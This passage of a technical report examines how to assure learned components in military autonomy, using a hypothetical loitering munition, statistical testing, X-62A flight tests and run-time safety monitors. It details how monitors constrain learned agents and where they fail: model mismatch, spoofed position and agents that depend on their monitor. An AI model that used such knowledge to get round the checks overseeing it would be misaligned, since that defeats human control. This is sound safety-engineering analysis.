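Nagy wants developers to first explain why ordinary software wouldn't be adequate, and argues that if they already know every input and output, they should write ordinary code. By that standard, machine learning is justified for the munition's recogniser but not for an area check. The British ministry accepts that imprecise requirements, lost traceability and unpredictable behaviour will make AI too risky for some applications, and forbids its use in them.

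Japan excludes some autonomous weapons before anyone writes a detailed specification. The defence minister announced guidelines for research and development on 6 June 2025, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'* reports that projects go through a risk, legal and technical review, and that the ministry won't permit research or development of lethal weapons in which AI selects and engages targets without human intervention. The invented munition works this way, so Japan would apparently reject it however good its recogniser was.

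Britain has no such list of excluded systems. Its ministry thinks that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, and that most concepts could eventually be delivered responsibly, with "meaningful human control". It pays special attention to uses of AI that apply physical force, and refers the most serious ethical risks to a senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. In terms of the three classes, Japan reserves the choice of target for people, while Britain could allow a statistical limit on that choice if officials accepted the remaining risk.

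JSP 936 sets the most detailed requirements of these documents for the statistical limits. Developers must describe the operating context, including the distribution of the training and test data, and must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. The directive also says that data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, the same four properties as in AMLAS, the York method. Both documents took these properties from a survey that two of AMLAS's developers co-wrote, so the match doesn't independently confirm the method.

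JSP 936, the British directive, gives teams discretion over many of its requirements. It uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, and the four data properties are only recommended, as is planning how to control a system that learns while in use. Teams that can't comply with a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The directive also sets no scale of dependability, so the officials who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

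American safety engineers have a more mechanical way to decide how much evidence to collect. They categorise the software by how autonomously it controls something dangerous, then combine that category with the severity of a possible accident to get a *criticality index*. The index determines the *level of rigor*, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation procurement command, takes these definitions from the military safety standard MIL-STD-882. The munition's recogniser would presumably need the strictest level, since it acts alone and can kill people.

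The procedure stops working for learned components at the level that requires rigorous analysis. This analysis includes code review, which Miller and Nagy consider impracticable for a function that relies on machine learning. They conclude that avoiding code review requires making the function less autonomous, for example by having a person confirm each target.

Nagy later worked on a substitute, with funding from the Navy's weapon safety authority. It has fourteen tasks in five stages, from requirements to testing. Many of them concern where the training data came from and whether it represents conditions in use. He developed the tasks on a project in which two robots delivered packages, with training data that had only five classes and 17 attributes. A battlefield would be a much harder test of the method. In his view, confidence in the training data was the "Achilles heel" of buying such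 systems, and in 2022 there was no official guidance on how much data was enough or how good it had to be.

By 2024 Nagy and three other Navy researchers had combined level-of-rigor tasks with AMLAS to help commanders decide whether to use a model on a particular mission. In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) suggest asking whether the surroundings match the training data and whether weak rigour undermines any part of the safety argument. These questions are a sensible way to compare the framework with the operating domain before launch, but the team concedes that testing and evaluating machine learning "is not settled science".

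All these procedures depend on who applies them. The Japan Times points out that officials of Japan's defence ministry screen the ministry's own projects, and that the screening will depend on how much companies disclose of their AI data, some of which is their intellectual property. Reviewers can't tell what specification the training pictures encode unless they can see them.

Civil aviation may eventually supply a more settled standard. The joint committee drafting ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, began by analysing why engineers can't rely on existing standards when working with AI (SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*). It released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target date moved from December 2025 to June 2026, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard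 as a draft, now due on 31 December.

Even if the committee meets that date, the supporting information and worked uses aren't due until June 2027. The separate study of reinforcement learning, due the same month, is a gap analysis of what the standard lacks for agents trained by reward. If the munition's makers trained its final dive with a reward, they would still have to devise their own way to show that the reward matched what command wanted.

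## What testing can show about learned behaviour

Suppose the specification allows the hypothetical munition to wrongly attack no more than one civilian bus in every 1,000 it meets. Testers can't check this limit by reading the weights, so they have to run trials and count the failures. They need so many trials that testing affects how often anyone can release a new version.

### Trials without a failure

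Let a trial be one mission in which the munition meets a bus, and a failure an attack on that bus. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A bad munition can get through by luck, so testers ask how bad it could be and still have a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

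After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that a munition's failure rate is no higher than an upper limit that depends on *n*. This means that a munition with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that the particular munition tested is good enough also depends on how good the maker's munitions usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

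| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to show a failure rate of at most 1%. They have to choose the plan before they start. If they plan for 299 trials and extend to 473 only when a single failure occurs, the probability that a munition with a 1% failure rate passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

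The munition's recogniser mislabelled 10 of 10,000 pictures in its original trials. The measured error rate was 0.1%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.17%. If only 200 of those pictures showed buses and it labelled them all correctly, its error rate on buses could still be 1.5%.

### A new version every week

If the makers release a version every week and each version needs 299 trials without a failure, the testers have to run 52 × 299 = 15,548 trials a year. A computer can easily process that many recorded scenes, but no test range could host that many missions.

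Even then, some bad versions will pass. If all 52 versions fail 1% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the testers should expect two or three to pass, and the chance that at least one does is 93%. Assuming that the makers never produce a good version is pessimistic, but the example shows that 95% confidence in each release gives much weaker protection over a year of releases. To keep the expected number of bad versions that pass to 0.05 a year, the testers would need 692 clean trials for each release, or 35,984 a year.

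A second training run can give a different model, so a manufacturer whose version fails could train another and submit it the same day. If it submitted 20 versions of the same quality, at least one would probably pass. An authority should therefore ask how many versions the manufacturer tried, as well as how the successful one performed.

Strict tests also reject some good versions. A recogniser that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials, and about a 50% chance in 692. A unit waiting for a model that recognises the enemy's new camouflage could lose a week because a good version failed by chance.

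### Evidence from an earlier version

Testers would need far fewer trials if they could count results from the previous version of a system, but doing so is risky even with ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that a programmer who corrects one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make the program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the program for a long time without a failure arising from it. The risk is probably greater with retraining, which can change millions of weights at once.

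Some evidence can still carry over, such as tests of the clock and any other software that the new recogniser can't affect. For the recogniser itself, testers can use the limit from the argument for freezing, which is that the new error rate can't exceed the old one plus *d*, the share of scenes that the two versions label differently. They can measure *d* without knowing the correct labels, by running both versions on the same recordings and comparing their labels. This is a form of what the Department of Defense manual calls differential testing.

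If tests have shown with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the two versions agree on all of 29,956 scenes picked at random from the conditions of use, then testers can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate, *d*, is at most 0.01%. Adding the two limits gives a failure rate of at most 0.11% for the new version. Confidence in this sum is at least 90%, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

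Makers retrain a model to change its behaviour, so a useful new version will label some scenes differently from the old one. If the two versions differ on 400 of 30,000 test scenes, testers need to check only those 400 to find every mistake that retraining introduced across the 30,000. They won't find an ambulance that both versions label as a tank, so the method depends on how well the old version was tested.

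Recordings are much less useful for testing software that steers. If a new agent turns left where the old one turned right, its camera captures images that the old recording doesn't contain, so testers have to repeat the flight in a simulator or in the air. They also can't transfer results between environments. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that reliability is a property of a program in a particular setting, and that nobody then knew how to predict it in one setting from tests in another.

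### What the numbers assume

The table applies only to independent trials. If the testers fly past the same 30 buses ten times each, and the recogniser's mistakes depend on the bus, they have 30 independent trials, not 300. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above 9.5%.

Testers also have to score each trial correctly. If they miss half of the wrongful attacks, a munition that attacks wrongly in 2% of trials passes as often as one that does so in 1% of trials under perfect scoring.

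The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the trials resemble use. Engineers can record how customers use a civilian system and copy those conditions, but a munition's testers have to guess where commanders will send it and how the enemy will respond.

### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

A learned system's accuracy can depend heavily on the test conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, describes an experimental US Air Force program that performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time.

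According to Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, 90% was the program's own estimate of how often it was right. It wasn't a measured result, although people often say that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Simpson blamed the training data for the errors. He didn't give the number of trials, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, his account doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

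For a weapon that acts alone, the false confidence is worse than the low accuracy. The munition's makers might program it to attack only when the recogniser's score is above 0.85, expecting it to hold fire in unfamiliar scenes. With a recogniser like the one Simpson described, it would probably have kept attacking. Testers therefore need to compare the scores with actual results in unfamiliar conditions, where identifications scored at 0.9 may be right only a quarter of the time.

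More recent public figures also show accuracy falling sharply in bad conditions. Maven is a Pentagon system that combines satellite images, drone video and other data to propose targets. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may understate what newer models can do, but no later figures appear to be public.

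Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same reporter that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate does not cover attacks on the wrong targets. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the environment where forces will use the system. It also suggests checking whether combinations of features that occur in the field occur in the test set. Such a check might have revealed that the Air Force program's training data had no near-vertical views, but it can't reveal a disguise that the enemy hasn't used yet.

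### Simulation and the search for failures

Testers can run thousands of trials in simulation, including trials of situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as children running towards a tank. A million simulated missions without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulator below about three in a million.

The rate in the real world could be much higher. Let *g* be the chance that a real mission fails although a simulated copy of it succeeds. Then

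real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *g*,

and only live trials can provide evidence about *g*. If the testers fly 59 missions and find no failure that the simulator missed, *g* could still be 5%. The million simulated missions can't bring the total below that, and if none of the 59 flights failed, they would have given a limit of 5% by themselves. To get more from the simulator, testers have to compare finer details than success and failure, such as the recogniser's scores and the path of the dive. If those match closely on every flight, there is good reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, though the reason is now partly an engineering judgement.

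In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their 1993 paper. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that scores the results could be trusted.

Testers also have to choose which missions to simulate or fly. The limits in the table apply only to a random sample of realistic missions, which will contain few rare situations. If a school bus in heavy dust appears in 1% of missions, 299 random missions will include about three. Testers can stage 299 of these encounters instead. If the munition passes them all, it fails in at most 1% of such encounters, which adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. That last limit would no longer hold if the enemy moved tanks onto a school route and made these encounters more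 common.

Another method is to test every pair of conditions instead of every combination. The stop-sign example from AMLAS has 1,728 combinations, but testers can choose 25 or fewer scenes that include every pair, such as the thickest fog with the heaviest rain. This is an efficient way to find a fault that two conditions cause together. However, testers learn almost nothing about how often the fault occurs, and they could miss a fault that needs three conditions.

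A search for failures goes further, because each result determines the next test. A program might start with a picture of a bus, then adjust the sun, the dust and the viewing angle, keeping each change that raises the "armoured vehicle" score, until the recogniser makes a mistake. This can find failures in an hour that a year of random trials would miss. But 12 mistakes in 10,000 attempts would not mean a failure rate of 0.12%, because the search favours conditions likely to cause mistakes. If it finds none, that may be because the search was poor.

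Live trials are slow, but they include the real sensor, processor and atmosphere, as well as any effects the simulator's designers overlooked. Testers can also combine live trials with simulation by flying a real aircraft against a simulated enemy. American engineers did this when they moved learned agents into a fighter.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. After the AlphaDogfight contest, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to move learned agents from simulation to live flight. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights in December 2022, when three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each tested their own agents. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. DARPA had planned to test on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that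 stage and saved a year or more.

The opponents and weapons on those flights were simulated, but the agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including some for a separate Air Force project on combat beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. He didn't describe the differences, which would be the most useful result for estimating *g*.

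In 2023 the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The engineers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on attacks. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes a colonel from the Test Pilot School as saying that the agents broke none of the training rules, which "codify the airmen's safety and ethical norms".

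The programme made 21 test flights, which DefenseScoop (2024) dates to between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. These changes make the safety record harder to interpret. If all 21 flights had used the same software and each counted as one trial, a clean record would put the rate of rule-breaking below about 13% per flight. If the team changed the software before every flight, each version flew once, and one clean flight rules out only rates above 95%.

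The truth probably lies between these figures. Each flight contained many separate tests, and some of the changes may not have affected the agents' behaviour. The Air Force release doesn't say how many lines belonged to the agents or how often their makers retrained them.

The flights are good evidence that engineers can test learned agents in a fighter without an accident while changing the software quickly, but weak evidence of how often any one agent would break a rule if no pilot were watching. Engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits much of this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system.

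### Flights in 2026

By December 2025 the Test Pilot School was upgrading the X-62A's mission systems to expand its use for testing autonomy, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. The next published results are in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which reports that an agent used data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A, instead of simulated target data, to fly the aircraft into position behind or near a real T-38 jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* dates the flights to April 2026.

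Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate. Success in all of 27 attempts would suggest a rate below about 10.5%, assuming the attempts were independent and used one version of the agent. The engineers had also arranged for the T-38 to be there. The sensor had to track it, but the agent apparently didn't have to decide whether it was an enemy. Army Recognition describes other tests on the X-62A, in which a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles.

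DARPA and the Air Force have converted several ordinary F-16s into test aircraft under the VENOM programme. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that ground tests and simulation began in 2024, piloted flights followed in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one of the F-16s in July. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch.

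The team fitted the equipment without changing the F-16's core software, according to DARPA (2026). Engineers should therefore be able to keep relying on decades of evidence about how that software flies the aircraft while they collect new evidence about the agents. Having several aircraft also makes it easier to fly one version many times, which the X-62A programme did little of in public. DARPA plans to use the fleet for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Its outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat.

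### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for the most demanding civil uses. If a flight control system had a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers with one copy would wait around 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

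Finding and correcting faults as testing proceeds doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment on six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. In one command and control system, total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold to increase the average running time between failures by a factor of about 3.6, from 289 to 1,054 units.

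Weapons may not need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because simpler and safer designs can leave users more exposed to the enemy. If the munition wrongly attacked a bus in one of every 1,000 half-hour missions, it would fail twice per 1,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. Testers can establish a rate like that with 2,995 trials.

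The task gets harder as the number of weapons grows. Suppose an army launches 10,000 munitions a year, each of which encounters a bus, and will accept one wrongful attack a year. The failure rate must then be no more than one in 10,000, and showing this takes 29,956 trials without a failure, about three times the number of munitions launched in a year. Simulation could supply that many trials, but the result would then depend on *g*.

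The 1993 papers drew a range of replies. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thought it important to do so where possible, because engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out a tension in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

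Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks whether software has to reach levels of reliability that testing can't confirm. For the munition, the answer depends on what else could stop a wrong label from leading to a strike. With an operator who catches nine out of ten mistakes, the recogniser could make ten times as many mistakes as it could without one, for the same number of wrongful attacks. That calculation fails if the disguises that fool the recogniser also tend to fool the operator.

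In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They also complained that some people used their argument to defend certification without any numbers. They had argued that when the evidence is insufficient, a system's owners can accept limited confidence, relax the requirement openly or decline to use the system. They saw relaxing the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't hide by overstating what the test results show.

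All these calculations treat the failure rate as constant. Butler and Finelli warn that if it changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it for each moment, which takes even more testing. If a munition learns in flight, testers who wanted to know its failure rate in the twentieth minute would have to run the munition through the first nineteen minutes many times.

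## Can a separate monitor keep learned behaviour within limits?

Testers would need much less evidence about a learned component if other software on board could stop it from breaking a limit. A safety monitor can do this well for some limits, even after the learned component has changed, but it helps far less with the choice of target.

### How a monitor takes over

Suppose a network steers the invented loitering munition by proposing an action, such as a left turn, several times a second. The monitor, which is ordinary software, predicts where each action would lead. If the munition could still get back to safety from there, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that the makers have already qualified.

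The monitor has to predict what the vehicle will do next, because a vehicle can be within its limits and already unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

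Let *C* be the set of states that respect the limits, where a state is a position, speed and heading taken together. Let b(*t*; *x*) be the state the munition reaches *t* seconds after the backup takes over in state *x*. The safe set is

*S* = { *x* : b(*t*; *x*) is in *C* for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

A state is in the safe set *S* if the backup could start there and never break a limit. The monitor allows an action only if the next state is also in *S*. Otherwise the backup takes over, and every state along its path is in *S* too. A munition that starts in *S* therefore stays in *S*, whatever the network proposes.

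The monitor predicts the backup manoeuvre for a limited time, because no computer can simulate an endless path, and checks that the manoeuvre ends somewhere the vehicle can remain. For example, a helicopter could hover, and a fixed-wing munition could circle well inside its square.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers needn't verify the monitor again when they change the component it supervises. Even if an update changed the recogniser's label on every picture, the monitor would still keep the munition in its square.

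However, the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. They also don't think a monitor removes the need for some confidence in the component it supervises.

Designers must also choose when the monitor returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the munition is safe, a network that keeps outputting commands to cross the boundary will trigger the monitor again almost immediately, and the munition may zigzag along the edge until its time runs out. A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as the munition being 500 metres inside the square.

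### Turning back at the boundary

Suppose the munition flies at 50 m/s and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn with 45° of bank. If *v* is the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the radius of the turn is

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 45°) = 50² / 9.81 ≈ 255 m.

A munition heading straight for the boundary gets 255 m closer before its turn brings it parallel to the boundary. If half a second passes between the measurement and the turn, the munition covers another 25 m. The monitor must therefore act at least 280 m before the boundary. The time needed to roll into the bank would add to the delay.

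A slanting approach needs less room. Let θ be the angle between the munition's course and a line straight at the boundary, and let τ be the delay. If the munition turns away from the boundary, the monitor must act at a distance of

*r*(1 − sin θ) + *v*τ cos θ.

If it turns the other way, the minus sign becomes a plus.

| Approach, with half a second of delay | Distance at which the monitor must act |
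|---|---|
| Head-on | 280 m |
| At 45°, turning away from the boundary | 92 m |
| At 45°, turning towards it first | 453 m |
| Head-on, with a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary | 370 m |

The wind adds 90 m because the munition drifts throughout the turn and has to turn slightly past parallel before it stops getting closer.

In still air, engineers could keep the munition 280 m from every edge, but this would reduce the usable area from 100 to about 89 square kilometres. A monitor that predicts the munition's path can let it fly right beside an edge, provided it isn't heading outwards. The monitor has to check all four edges at once, because near a corner a turn away from one edge may take the munition across another.

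Errors in position add to these distances. With the 600 m drift that jamming might cause, the monitor has to act 880 m before the boundary on a head-on approach. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could cause a worse failure, because the monitor would apply its rule correctly but to a false position.

Once the munition dives, turning is no longer enough to keep it within the boundary. The monitor has to compare the predicted point of impact with the boundary while the munition is still high enough to pull up. Below that height, the monitor can only disable the warhead, which does not prevent the impact.

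### The F-16's ground collision system

F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014, although it supervises human pilots instead of a learned component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

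In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that putting collision prevention last seems odd. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

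To decide how late the system could act, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The record is good, though the counts vary. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 and 13. These are probably successive versions of one tally. Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened without the system. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves by a different version on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts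 only one as definite.

Calculating Auto GCAS's success rate requires both the number of saves and the number of times it should have acted but didn't. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

Auto GCAS does this without assessing the pilot's tactics. It compares a predicted path with the terrain in the same way whether the pilot is diving to attack a convoy, diving to escape a missile or unconscious. Because it intervenes only at the last moment, it rarely restricts what pilots do. A weapon's makers could enforce an area limit in the same way, leaving the learned component free to choose its route within that area.

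Designers of a munition's monitor couldn't copy Auto GCAS's priorities unchanged, though. Auto GCAS stays off when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which is sensible with a pilot on board. If the munition no longer has a reliable position, its monitor should presumably do the opposite and prevent any attack. Unnecessary interventions also matter less in a munition, because they lose a target but don't erode a pilot's trust. Designers can therefore use bigger buffers, at least until commanders object to the number of aborted attacks.

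### Monitors for area and altitude in flight

A monitor has also enforced an area limit on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used to test learned agents. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version that doesn't switch abruptly to the backup. It mixes the two commands, so the aircraft receives

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command.

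λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set.

The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and area. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the monitor prevented it every time. However, 14 successes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so confidence in the monitor has to come mostly from the mathematics and from how well the model matches the real jet.

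An earlier test on a much smaller aircraft suggests how precise the same technique can be. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) reports that a pilot flew a drone towards a virtual barrier at 104 km/h and tried to push it through, but the software stopped it 1.7 m short.

A pilot who is trying to break a limit is a harder test than one who strays towards it. But a learned agent might find a combination of commands that no pilot would think of, so it would be valuable to repeat the tests with an agent at the controls.

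### Agents that depend on their monitor

Engineers can leave the monitor on while an agent trains by reinforcement learning, so that bad attempts do no damage. But the agent may then never learn to stay within the limits by itself.

To find out how often this happens, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents in simulation (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). The three tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. The team trained some agents without a monitor and others with one, in some cases subtracting points whenever the monitor intervened. They then tested every agent with the monitor on and off.

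These are the docking results for one training algorithm and one type of monitor:

| Training with a monitor | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the first row clearly depended on the monitor. Those in the last row didn't, and the pendulum agents did equally well with and without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent and that a penalty makes this less likely. They also conclude that chance strongly affects the outcome, since agents trained the same way from different random starting points turned out differently. Across all their experiments, the agents that did best without a monitor were generally those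 that had trained without one and lost points for breaking a limit.

An agent's dependence on its monitor may not matter if the monitor is always on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes this view, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further by training agents to cooperate with the monitor they will have in use. But a weapon's monitor could fail, or an officer could switch it off in an emergency. An agent that depended on the monitor could then lose much of its competence as well as the limit on its behaviour. Testers should therefore measure the agent's performance in simulation with the monitor off, even if nobody intends to use it that way.

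There is also good evidence that monitors help. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a small simulated grid with lava they could slip into. Those with a monitor broke the safety rule only a few times, while an agent without one earned a reasonable reward but broke the rule throughout training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing the monitor, along with the penalty for triggering it, roughly doubled a measure of deviation on one balancing task and tripled it for a simulated quadrotor.

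*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained under a monitor can eventually perform as well as one trained with the limits in mind, provided the monitor keeps the agent in the safe set. This condition is hard to meet for complicated vehicles, where engineers may have to train the monitor too, whose own learned behaviour would then need limiting. *FAITH* (2026) uses a neural network as its monitor and acknowledges that its equivalent result therefore gives no guarantee for the controller in use.

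### Proving limits on the network itself

Engineers can use *formal verification* instead of supervising a network. They try to prove that the network never breaks a limit for any input in a stated range, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried.

Researchers have used ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision, as a test case. Its designers first computed the advice as a huge table, then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less memory. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network has 300 neurons. It takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that each network has about 13,000 parameters.

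A neuron in these networks outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of *z*. Fixing which neurons are on reduces the whole network to linear equations, and checking a limit becomes a standard calculation. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Verification programs avoid checking most of them. Take a toy network with one input *x* between 0 and 3 and the score

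*s* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

Suppose engineers want to prove that *s* is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so a quick estimate puts *s* between −2 and 3, which doesn't rule out a negative value. The program then splits the range at *x* = 1. Below 1, the second neuron is off, so *s* = *x*, which is not negative. Above 1, both neurons are on, so *s* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. These two cases cover every input, so *s* is never negative.

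*Reluplex* (2017) applied a more sophisticated search to ACAS Xu and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Traversing the Local Polytopes* checked the networks against ten safety properties from an earlier paper and found that some networks violated some of them. *Automated Repair* shows regions where a network's advice is unsafe although the original table's advice was safe, so training had introduced the mistakes.

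Current programs work on far larger networks, but usually to answer narrower questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a vision transformer and the image network VGG-16. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the munition's recogniser. The programs can't necessarily settle every question about a benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

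The maximum size of network that engineers can check therefore depends on what they want to prove. With a few hundred neurons, they can prove that a limit holds across whole regions of possible encounters. With a large image network, they typically check whether the label stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. For the munition, that could show that slight changes in brightness won't make the network label one photographed bus as a tank. It wouldn't cover the same bus seen from the other side. Engineers couldn't use the program to prove the limit for all buses, because nobody can define a bus in pixels.

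Verification programs can also make mistakes. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is a particular problem because a network may give slightly different scores on different processors, which can change whether it breaks the limit in a borderline case. A proof about the makers' version of a network may therefore not hold on the munition's own processor.

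The method suits small learned controllers best. If a network as small as ACAS Xu's steered the munition, engineers could run the same proofs on every retrained version before release.

### Target identity

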